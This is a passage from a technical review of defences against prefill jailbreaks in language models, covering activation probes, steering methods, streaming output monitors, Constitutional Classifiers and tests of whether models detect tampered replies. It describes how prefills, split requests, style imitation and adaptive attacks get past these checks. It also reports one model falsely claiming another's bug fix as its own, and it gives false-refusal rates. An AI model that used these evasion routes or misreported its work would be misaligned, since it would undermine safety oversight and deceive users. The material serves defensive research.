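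Zhang and colleagues wanted much longer prefills than earlier studies had used, so they fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They cut these answers at various depths, up to 2,500 tokens, and used them as prefills. For models without a separate check, they looked for a refusal phrase in the 50 tokens after the prefill.

A 25-token prefill cut the refusal rates of several open-weight models on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused fewer than 25% of the requests after a 100-token prefill. With rethinking, it refused more than 95% even after 500 tokens. Anthropic's interface doesn't give access to the template, so the researchers imitated the header by adding another assistant message that contained only the word "assistant". It doesn't give access to activations either, so they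 couldn't test the probe on Claude. On the open-weight models, the probe detected nearly 100% of the prefills at every depth, although its training examples went no deeper than 500 tokens.

The table compares defences for Gemma 2 9B after a 500-token prefill. The refusal rates are ranges over four collections of harmful requests. The last two columns show false refusals on XSTest and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

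| Defence | Harmful requests refused | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
| Recovery training | 47–61% | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Asking the model whether its reply is harmful | 95–99% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Guard model, Llama Guard 4 | 91–95% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Guard model, Granite Guardian 3.3 | 96–100% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 79–94% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
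| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Recovery training still helped at 500 tokens, compared with the 100 that Qi and colleagues used in training, but it failed on roughly half the requests. The false refusals in the top two rows are the model's own. Those in the other rows are harmless replies that a check flagged, so users would also get the model's own refusals.

The probe's score may overstate how well it detects harmful content. A jailbroken GPT model wrote both the harmful answers used to train it and the prefills used to test it, while the harmless examples came from other sources. The probe could therefore have learned to detect that model's style as well as harmful content. *J-Anchor* provides a partial check, because its 500-token prefills came from an altered Gemma 3 model. With the published probe, at most 0.3% of these attacks succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B and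 at most 2.5% on Qwen3 8B, so the GPT model's style can't explain most of the result.

### How a prefill wears down refusal

Any-Depth Alignment detects a harmful reply and stops it. *J-Anchor* instead alters the model's activations so that the model goes back to refusing. It builds on a measurement of how a prefill changes two internal signals, one for harm and one for refusal.

To read these signals, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation in the middle of the network would make more likely in the output. They listed words associated with refusing, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and words associated with harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". The lens turned each list into directions in the model's activations. The score for a direction is

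z = (c − μ) / σ

Here c measures how closely the current activation aligns with the direction, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of c across harmless conversations. A score of zero therefore means that c equals its average for harmless conversations.

Both scores fell as the model processed a harmful prefill. By the end of the prefill, the refusal score had dropped to about the harmless level, while the harm score was still above it. The researchers call this refusal-state erosion. In attacks that failed, the refusal score recovered more strongly once the model began to write. Kwon had measured the harm signal only in the prompt. These readings show that a weaker form of it also lasts through the prefill.

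### Restoring the refusal signal

J-Anchor records both scores at the assistant header, just before the prefill begins. If neither is high enough, the software does nothing, and the model answers as usual. Otherwise, it sets a target for each refusal direction:

target = ρ × max( R₀ , H₀ )

R₀ and H₀ are the refusal and harm scores at the header, and ρ is a strength setting of 2 or 3, depending on the model. In an invented example, R₀ is 1, H₀ is 1.5 and ρ is 2, so the target is 3. If the refusal score drops to 0.2 during the prefill, the software adds enough of the refusal direction to raise it to about 3. When the model is writing its own tokens, the software raises the score to 3 only if it falls below its original value of 1.

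The researchers describe this as restoring only the refusal that the prefill has removed. The software does intervene only where the prefill has weakened refusal, but it aims for more than the original level, because the target is two or three times the larger of the original scores.

They tested four open-weight models, with reasoning switched off in the two Qwen models. A short fixed prefill succeeded on 54% to 89% of requests without a defence and on at most 5% with J-Anchor. The next table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT after a 500-token prefill, including those from the researchers' own runs of Any-Depth Alignment.

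| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92.3% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 91.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

No method was best on every model. The results for Gemma 4 are also hard to interpret, because corrections along random directions worked almost as well, leaving an attack success rate of 0.3%. On the other three models, random directions left it between 53% and 81%. Kwon saw similar variation in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where some random directions restored no refusals and others restored up to 60%. Any sufficiently strong disturbance may therefore stop Gemma 4 from continuing the harmful answer. The success rate can't confirm this, because empty and irrelevant replies count as safe.

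### Effects on harmless requests

J-Anchor had little effect on mathematics, changing no model's score by more than three points on two sets of 100 problems. J-Anchor's false refusals on XSTest were also close to those of the undefended models, but the comparison with Any-Depth Alignment depends heavily on which judge is used. Each entry below gives the rate according to WildGuard, a safety classifier, followed by the rate according to DeepSeek-Flash, a general-purpose model.

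| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% / 7% | 41% / 12% | 8% / 7% | 8% / 7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12% / 9% | 38% / 19% | 60% / 13% | 16% / 16% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 6% / 4% | 48% / 20% | 41% / 5% | 6% / 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4% / 3% | 26% / 12% | 21% / 3% | 6% / 5% |

WildGuard counted far more false refusals from the probe than from J-Anchor on three of the four models, but DeepSeek-Flash counted slightly fewer on all four. The judges may differ because the probe cut some replies off partway, and DeepSeek-Flash could have accepted these as attempts to help. Users who get half an answer would probably find WildGuard's count more accurate.

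The mathematics scores also suggest that the probe interrupted harmless replies. With the probe running, Qwen3.5's scores fell by 8 and 12 points on the two sets, and Gemma 4's fell by 9 and 3. *J-Anchor* had to train its own probes for these two models. With the published probes, Llama 3.1's scores didn't change and Qwen3 8B's fell by at most 3 points. Probe quality thus seems to vary between models, so a company should measure false alarms on its own model and customers' requests.

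The rethinking figures are probably too high, because the researchers searched for a wider range of refusal phrases in replies to harmless requests than in replies to harmful ones. Searching for phrases is error-prone in any case, since a letter declining an invitation might contain "I cannot" without being a refusal to answer the request.

According to DeepSeek-Flash, J-Anchor also raised Gemma 4's false refusal rate from 3% to 12% on OKTest, another collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. These tests included no prefills, so they don't show whether the model would still continue a developer's half-finished JSON. It probably would, because the software determines, before it reaches the prefill, whether to act.

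### Cost, access and delay

| Defence | Extra work | Access it needs | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | A second model for two tokens | Both models' token probabilities | At the start of the reply |
| Rethinking | Up to 20 tokens per check | Control over the template | At the next check |
| Probe | About one token per check | Reading activations | At the next check |
| J-Anchor | Corrections in nearly half the layers | Reading and changing activations | At every token, including the prefill |

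Any-Depth Alignment adds more computation the more often it checks the reply. With a check every 25 tokens, the probe adds about 4% to the number of generation steps, and rethinking adds up to 80%. Rethinking every 100 tokens adds up to 20%. Zhang and colleagues measured about 25 milliseconds per probe check regardless of the reply's length, whereas a separate guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds to process 10,000 tokens.

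J-Anchor generates no extra tokens, but it needs the most access. The serving software must be able to change activations during generation, and someone must compute the lens for each new model. Its strength setting also has to suit the model, because higher values cause more false refusals.

With periodic checks, a harmful reply can continue until the next check. That is a sentence or two if the checks are 25 tokens apart, and a paragraph if they are 100 tokens apart. A server can keep this text from the user by holding back each stretch until it passes the check. It should also run the first check immediately after a prefill, before the model adds anything. J-Anchor corrects the activations from the prefill's first token, so it acts without this delay, but nothing stops the reply if the correction fails.

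Checking only at the end can miss many unsafe replies. Zhao and colleagues built a different check, which adds the words "Note that this is" to the reply so far and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". Against one automated jailbreak on Qwen2.5 7B, 29% of replies were safe with a single check at the end, compared with 27% without any. Checking at a random 5% of the steps raised the figure to 93%. On Mistral 7B, the final check alone reached 87%, so the benefit of checking earlier varies between models.

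### Attackers who know the defence

None of the prefills in these tests was tailored to the defence. An attacker who knows how J-Anchor works could target its weak point, which is probably the decision whether to act. J-Anchor stays off if the request doesn't look harmful at the assistant header. Kwon's probe, which read activations at a similar position, gave much lower scores to harmful requests with unfamiliar wording. The *J-Anchor* tests used plainly worded requests, so they don't show what happens when someone both disguises the request and prefills the reply.

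Any-Depth Alignment is less exposed to this problem because it also depends on what the model has written. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four prompt-based jailbreaks, none of them designed to get past its checks. The table shows the average attack success rates on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 7.5% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2% |
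| Qwen2.5 7B | 95% | 31.5% | 5% |
| Ministral 8B | 98% | 60% | 2% |

Rethinking depends on the model's own tendency to refuse, so it works poorly on models with weak safety training. The probe can detect harm even when the model wouldn't refuse.

Fine-tuning can weaken the probe too. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B on harmless data, the probe still caught more than 99% of 100-token prefills, but one of the jailbreaks, AutoDAN, succeeded on 44% of requests, up from 2%. Running the checks with the original weights, while the fine-tuned model wrote the reply, reduced AutoDAN's success rate to 34%. A company that updates its model should therefore retrain the probe and repeat the tests.

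Low success rates for standard attacks are weak evidence that a defence will stop determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates had been near zero in most of the original evaluations. Those 12 didn't include Any-Depth Alignment or J-Anchor. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) reported tests of a similar probe against informed attackers, but according to a note added in November 2026, errors in the evaluation code leave the results unsupported.

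### Who can switch these defences off

SafeDecoding, Any-Depth Alignment, J-Anchor and refusal-gated decoding all run in the software around the model, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their method for servers that the operator controls.

On such a server, the defences are most useful when the company has to accept prefills from legitimate customers, or when its limits on prefilling might fail. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a probe with the weights so that hosting companies don't have to train one, but the developer can't make anyone use it.

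## Monitoring the output for harm

An output monitor judges the text of a reply, so it can catch harmful content however someone obtained it. Prefills, high temperatures, logit biases and rigid schemas help an attacker only if the model then writes harmful text. The monitor can be a separate program that needs no access to the model's activations or template, which suits a company that rents its model through an API. Like the defences that act during generation, it protects a service only while the operator keeps it running.

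### What the monitor has to read

Suppose a model's new text is "about 40 grams, stirred in slowly until it dissolves". These words could come from a jam recipe or from instructions for making a poison. The request usually shows which, but someone who can prefill the reply can leave the substance out of the request and name it only in the prefill. A monitor that receives the request and the new text, but not the prefill, then has no evidence of harm.

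Anthropic found a related gap in its own monitors, the Constitutional Classifiers. The first version used one classifier for the request and another for the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful request across a long, harmless-looking prompt, or had the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones. The reply classifier couldn't read the prompt, so it had little chance of recognising these replies as harmful. The researchers replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the conversation before it. Paid attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate.

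A deployed monitor should receive the prefill, which Struppek and colleagues did not give to their judges. The monitor may then flag a reply in which the model went back to refusing, because the prefill itself contains harmful text. Blocking such a reply does little damage, since the customer wrote the harmful part, but it makes the service's logs misleading. The monitor could therefore produce two scores, one for the whole turn and one for the text the model added, read in context.

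If customers can read the model's reasoning, the monitor has to cover that too. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test set of replies that include reasoning and ran several monitors after every sentence. WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and the version of Qwen3Guard designed for finished replies each wrongly flagged between 45% and 59% of the safe replies at some point. Many of these errors probably occurred because a model may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it.

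### Monitors that read only the request

Like Kwon's linear probe, any classifier that reads only the request is unaffected by prefills. The probe flagged every harmful request in the prefill experiments and none of a set of ordinary instructions. As Kwon points out, these figures measure only how well it sorts requests.

The probe was much less accurate on unfamiliar wording. On XSTest, it flagged 12% of the harmless requests, and its average score for the harmful ones was just below the flagging threshold. When Kwon trained it on harmful requests from several sources, it caught more harmful requests but also flagged 64% of the harmless ones in XSTest.

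Better training won't help if the request contains nothing harmful. An attacker who controls the prefill can send a harmless request and put the real subject in the opening of the reply. A service that accepts prefills should treat them as customer input and check the request and prefill together before the model writes anything. This check can still miss harm that first appears in the model's own text.

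### Waiting for the finished reply

A monitor that runs after the last token has the most evidence. Qwen3Guard has one version for finished replies and another that works during generation, so the two approaches can be compared fairly directly. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) lists both versions' F1 scores, which are high only if a monitor catches most harmful replies and raises few false alarms. The 8-billion-parameter versions averaged 83.6 for finished replies and 80.4 during generation across six collections of replies.

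That accuracy comes with a delay. The service can show the text as the model writes it and withdraw it later, but by then the user may have copied it. Or it can hold back the whole reply until the monitor has approved it, which leaves the user with nothing to read in the meantime. At 40 tokens per second, the model takes four seconds to write a reply of 160 tokens and 100 seconds to write one of 4,000. When nobody is waiting, as when software processes a batch of documents overnight, holding back each reply causes almost no inconvenience.

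### Three ways to judge an unfinished reply

A streaming monitor can stop a harmful reply early, but it has to classify text whose meaning may depend on what comes next. Researchers have tried counting harmful tokens, forecasting the rest of the reply and checking one sentence at a time.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, took the first approach with their Streaming Content Monitor. They trained it on 29,000 requests with replies. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and the researchers then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful. The monitor gives each token j a score cⱼ and stops the reply at the first token i for which

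Σⱼ 1[ cⱼ ≥ θ ] ≥ k

The sum runs over the tokens from 1 to i, and 1[…] equals 1 when the score reaches the threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The reply therefore ends at the k-th harmful token. Raising k increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful replies caught from about 99% to 91%.

The table shows why a streaming monitor needs its own training. All three rows use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

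| Monitor | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, run once on the finished reply | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary classifier, run after every token | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | 97.2% | 2.3% |

With smaller models, the ordinary classifier run on finished replies did slightly better overall than the streaming monitor. On average, the streaming monitor stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens.

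Because the count never resets, long replies are more likely to trigger a false alarm. Suppose k is 3 and each token independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly flagged. The monitor would then stop about 0.4% of harmless 300-token replies and 58% of harmless 3,000-token replies. A company that expects long replies could count only the flags within a recent stretch of text.

StreamGuard, which Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, introduced in April 2026, estimates where a reply is heading. The words "The first step is to" aren't harmful, but after a request for a dangerous recipe most continuations would be. To create a training target for a partial reply, the researchers had other models complete it M times and averaged a judge's harm scores:

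vₜ = (1/M) Σₘ H( x, y₁, …, yₜ, continuation m )

H is the judge's score, from 0 to 1. The target is the average H across 16 continuations, four from each of two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models. If the judge scored 12 of them as 1 and the rest as 0, the target would be 0.75. The finished monitor stops a reply after two consecutive tokens whose forecasts count as unsafe.

The 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of 813 harmful replies by the end of the first harmful sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard's streaming version missed 7.9%. In a collection of harmless replies that resemble harmful ones, StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5%. Each decision took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds in the measured pairings. Even the slowest took slightly less time than an 8-billion-parameter model needs to write a token.

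Each sampled continuation resembles a prefilled reply, because a model continues text that it may not have written. The forecast therefore depends on how the models that write the continuations behave after a harmful opening. When Kavumba and colleagues used only Llama 3 8B for the continuations, the monitor was on time in 93.8% of cases, and in 85.9% when they used only Qwen2.5 7B. If a service's own model has had recovery training, the monitor may stop some replies that were about to become refusals.

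Yu and colleagues argue that a single token carries too little meaning to judge for harm, and that waiting for the whole reply is too late. Their monitor, SentGuard, published in June 2026, checks the text at the end of each sentence. They trained it on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the sentence where harm first appears. A buffer holds each sentence until SentGuard has approved it, while the model writes the next one. If SentGuard's estimated probability that the text so far is unsafe reaches a threshold, the service stops the reply without sending the user the sentence that triggered the stop.

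Across five test collections, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful replies within the first two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe replies at some point, and 15.2% on the worst collection. Each check ran while the model kept writing and took 36 milliseconds, usually less than the model needed to write a sentence. The monitor therefore added only 36 milliseconds to a typical reply at speeds up to 160 tokens per second. Pausing the model for each check would have added 576 milliseconds.

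The researchers used different replies and counted early detection differently, so these results don't show which design is best. The designs suit different services, though. SentGuard's buffer keeps a harmful sentence from the user if the check catches it, whereas a token-level monitor needs a separate delay to do so. Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text for the most severe kinds of harm, because their token-level monitor releases all the text between the start of the harm and the alarm.

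### Judging the reply or only the request

A monitor can detect harm in the first sentence of a reply by judging the request alone, because in most training data a harmful request leads to a reply that is harmful from its first word. Lenin and colleagues found that the first version of their streaming monitor, HaloGuard 2.0, largely relied on the request in this way. In its initial training data, 97.8% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token.

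The monitor was tested on 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The monitor flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply. When it flagged a harmful reply, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

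Judging only the request causes few problems when the request is plainly harmful, since blocking a refusal deprives the user of nothing useful. It causes more problems when a request merely sounds dangerous and the answer is safe, or when the request is innocent and a prefill introduces harm. In the second case, the request contains nothing for the monitor to flag.

The researchers corrected the monitor with 106,043 further replies, in which every safe reply had an unsafe counterpart from the same model to the same request. About half of the unsafe replies began with safe text, such as a refusal, before turning harmful. The researchers then averaged the weights of the original and corrected monitors, which gave the best overall accuracy but lost some of the correction. In an earlier round, the corrected monitor alone caught 73% of replies that turned harmful partway through, and the averaged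 monitor caught 48%. On six public collections, the released version misses 19.5% of harmful replies and flags 14.3% of harmless ones.

The Streaming Content Monitor can't depend mainly on the same shortcut of judging only the request. About 37% of the harmless replies in its dataset answered harmful requests, so a monitor using the shortcut would have flagged roughly 37% of harmless replies. The Streaming Content Monitor flagged 2.3%. The ordinary classifier run after every token did flag 37%, as the shortcut would, but Li and colleagues attribute that figure to the difference between complete and partial text.

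The evidence for the other two monitors is less clear. Harm began in the first sentence in 91% of the replies that Kavumba and colleagues used to measure timing, so those results provide little evidence about harm that starts later. Yu and colleagues counted sentences from the start of the reply rather than the start of the harm. However, both monitors had fairly low false positive rates on safe replies to alarming requests, which suggests that the reply affects their classifications.

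### Constitutional Classifiers since 2025

Anthropic has published the most extensive tests of monitors against people trying to defeat them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They had language models use it to generate harmful and harmless conversations, then trained one classifier on the requests and another on the replies. At each token, the reply classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the service stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold. The rules mainly covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results don't apply to other kinds of harm.

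The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of their forbidden questions. No participant found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

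One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit the software around the classifier. The classifier correctly flagged the harmful replies, but the server sent up to 128 more tokens after each flag. Defenders therefore need to test what reaches the user as well as what the classifier flags.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by making most checks very cheap. A linear probe first reads the guarded model's activations as it writes. Unlike the probe in Any-Depth Alignment, it doesn't need inserted tokens. If its score is high enough, the software sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

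final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers ran the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The combination works partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, so one can often correct the other. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

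The table compares the four tested systems. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
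| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The later systems clearly need less computation, but their ranking by security is less certain. The last three systems differ by only a few discoveries, and the guarded models, questions and payments also changed between tests. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

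### Tests on prefilled replies

Researchers have mostly tested these monitors on harmful text that didn't come from a prefill.

| Monitor | Text in the main tests |
|---|---|
| Kwon's prompt-side probe | Requests followed by a prefill that the probe doesn't read |
| Streaming Content Monitor | Ordinary replies from the same dataset as its training examples |
| StreamGuard | Ordinary replies from public collections |
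| SentGuard | Ordinary replies from public collections, and replies with reasoning |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Ordinary replies from public collections, and matched pairs |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Jailbreaks by people and by automated methods, with no separate figure for prefills |

Two studies described earlier provide more direct evidence. Two guard models caught nearly all the 500-token prefills in the Any-Depth Alignment experiments, but the two judges in Struppek's study often disagreed about prefilled replies.

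When a monitor receives the whole turn, ordinary tests still help show how well it detects harmful answers that continue from a prefill, because these can look just like answers the model began itself. The tests are less informative about replies that start harmful and then turn into a refusal. HaloGuard's training labels mark every token after the harm begins as unsafe, including any later refusal, so it would probably keep flagging the reply after the model starts refusing. Long prefills may also exceed the length a monitor can process. HaloGuard's training examples had at most 2,048 tokens, and for longer replies it checks one stretch at the start and another at the end, which can leave the middle unchecked.

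A company can test its monitor on the prefilled replies from its model tests. The test set should include replies that continue the harm, replies that return to refusing, and harmless prefills such as half-finished JSON. The company should run the monitor both with and without the prefill to measure how much detection would suffer if a software change stopped passing the prefill to the monitor.

### When harmful replies are rare

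Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful replies are rare. Suppose a service sends a million replies, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that detects 95% of harmful replies and has a false positive rate of 0.5% would flag about 95 harmful replies and 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless replies | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

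If π is the share of replies that are harmful, TPR the detection rate and FPR the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

π × TPR / [ π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR ]

Here, 95 of about 5,095 flagged replies, or 1.9%, are actually harmful. If the service blocks every flagged reply, it interrupts about 53 harmless replies for each harmful one it stops. That may be acceptable when screening for help with weapons of mass destruction, where a single success could be disastrous, but probably not when screening for mild rudeness.

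A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it confirms 95% of the true alarms and only 2% of the false ones, about 90 true and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half are correct. However, the system misses about five more harmful replies. The benefit depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If both flag chemistry homework as weapons research, the second will confirm the first's false alarms. Even Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate would mean 500 refusals in a million exchanges. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful and the system caught them all, 80% of its refusals would still be false alarms.

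Human review is practical only after such filtering. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing the original 5,095 alarms would take about 170 hours, while reviewing the remaining 190 would take about six. Reviewers still act too late to stop a reply that the user is already reading, so their decisions are more useful for correcting the monitor's threshold and finding accounts that misuse the service.

The share of correct alarms also depends on which traffic the monitor covers. Suppose 10,000 of the million replies began with a customer's prefill, and 80 of the 100 harmful replies were among them. On this group, the same monitor would raise 76 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 60% of its alarms would be correct. If a service's own records show a similar concentration of harm, it can more easily justify blocking flagged replies that began with a prefill than other flagged replies.

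An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get a harmful reply past the monitor, but is also easier to find. If the monitor has an independent 5% chance of missing each harmful reply, someone who obtains 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. That account would also trigger about 19 alarms, while a harmless account with 20 replies would have only about a 0.01% chance of triggering three or more. In practice, false alarms aren't independent, since a toxicologist's legitimate questions may trigger the monitor repeatedly, so a person should review the conversations before the company restricts an account.

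## Detecting that a reply was tampered with

Detecting tampering means determining whether the model wrote the text or someone inserted it. An output monitor can find harmful text without showing where it came from, since text from either source can be harmful or harmless.

| | The model wrote it | Someone inserted it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | An answer to a jailbreak prompt | A harmful opening for the reply |
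| Harmless text | An ordinary reply | A developer's half-finished JSON |

A company should decide whether to block a reply based on how harmful it is, because harmful text does the same damage whoever wrote it. Authorship matters when the company investigates what went wrong. If the model wrote a harmful passage unaided, the company needs to look at the model's training. If a customer planted the passage in an earlier turn, the company needs to fix its interface or look into the customer's account.

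A service that keeps conversations on its own server can look up who wrote each part. A service without such records can ask the model whether it wrote the text, calculate how likely the model was to write it, or examine the model's internal activations.

### Asking a model about harmless text

A model that disowns a harmful passage may have recognised that someone else wrote it, or may just be rejecting the content. Wang and colleagues measured prefill awareness, a model's ability to tell text it wrote from text inserted into its turn. To separate recognition from rejection of the content, they used harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters. They worded each of 1,527 questions in seven ways and kept those on which the tested model chose the same option every time. They could then insert text arguing for the option the model normally rejects.

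The researchers tampered with a different part of the conversation in each of three tests. In the first, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning and stopped mid-sentence. In the second, they wrote roughly the first 25 words of its answer. In the third, they made up a complete earlier reply and then asked the model for a final choice.

The researchers measured two outcomes, detection and resistance. Detection means the model answered "not me" when later asked whether it had written all its text. Resistance means its final choice differed from the inserted one, whether or not it flagged anything. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5.

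| What the researchers inserted | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never answered "not me" about replies the researchers had not edited (a 0% false positive rate), so a "not me" from this model was strong evidence of tampering. Its "me" answers were only weak evidence that nobody had tampered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the edits to its reasoning and 66% of the edits to its answer, with a false positive rate of up to 4%. Four of the eight tested models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, detected almost none of the edits.

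The last two columns show why the researchers measured detection and resistance separately. When the researchers wrote the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 often recognised that the text was not its own but still followed it. When they invented an earlier turn, the model was more likely to change its answer without flagging the turn. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across all the models and tests.

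### Style and preference

In that experiment, Opus 4.5 had written the inserted text itself, in separate conversations where the researchers asked it to argue for a given option. When the researchers had other models, such as GPT-4o-mini, rephrase the text without changing the argument, Opus 4.5's odds of detecting it rose 4.7-fold, enough to raise a detection rate of 34% to about 71%. The rephrasing had essentially no effect on resistance. It raised the odds of detection 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but had no effect on Gemini 3 Flash.

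By contrast, preference affected resistance much more than detection. Text that argued against Opus 4.5's usual choice multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 and the odds of detection by 1.7, compared with text that supported it. The effect on resistance is partly built into the measure, because a model has little reason to depart from text that supports its usual choice.

A model can apparently resist a prefill without recognizing that someone else wrote it. On more serious questions, about ethics or statements such as a wish for power, Opus 4.5's resistance to edited reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its accuracy at detecting the edits fell almost to chance. It usually treated the inserted position as its own mistake or as a leading question, and almost never said that someone else had written it. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly every harmful prefill in Brůna's tests, but it flagged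 only 37% of harmless insertions even when Wang and colleagues rewrote them in pirate dialect.

Detection depends so much on style that imitation defeats it. When the researchers gave Opus 4.5 five of its ordinary answers to imitate while writing the insertions, its detection rates fell to 6% for reasoning and 0% for answers and earlier turns. Sonnet 4.5's rates fell to 4% for reasoning and 3% for answers. Anyone who can send a model a few ordinary questions can collect such examples.

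### The wording of the question

In their standard question, Wang and colleagues said that someone might have inserted text, and they required an immediate answer. When they asked only whether the model had written every word, Opus 4.5 detected every kind of tampering less often. When they let it reason first, it detected 95% of the edits to its reasoning. Either letting it reason or describing the signs of a prefill in detail also raised its accuracy on invented earlier turns from near chance to about 70%.

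The 95% figure may not carry over to a hidden reasoning channel, because the researchers put the reasoning in the visible reply, after an opening "thinking" tag, as in Brůna's tests of Claude. In 97% of the cases where Opus 4.5 detected this kind of edit, it cited an odd structure, mainly the tag. A real edit to the reasoning channel wouldn't leave that clue. However, a model's stated reason isn't always the cause of its answer, and the untouched replies printed as examples for this test also contain the tag, so the tag may not fully explain why the model flagged the edited replies and not the untouched ones.

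A system prompt that described prefill attacks also raised Opus 4.5's detection rates by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45. But with this warning, the model departed from 12% of untampered earlier turns, up from 1%. In a deployed service, the same warning could make a model abandon positions it had actually taken.

### Clues unrelated to authorship

In longer conversations, models often judged authorship by features that had little to do with who wrote the text. Wang and colleagues gave six models complete transcripts and asked each model whether it had written them. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on its own text and its accuracy on text it didn't write. Guessing gives 50%. With the standard question, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on programming tasks but 52% on casual chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on programming tasks and 74% on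 casual chats.

Part of the explanation was a software artefact. When the testing program reloaded saved conversations with GPT-5.2, it added a hidden tag with an encoded message number to each assistant message. The tag appeared in the raw requests but not in the transcripts testers read. Opus 4.5 cited it as proof that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags lowered Opus 4.5's measured rate on chats from 34% to 10% but raised it on programming tasks from 43% to 51%.

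Some models also tended to claim successful work as their own. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a software bug, claimed the fix as its own, and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

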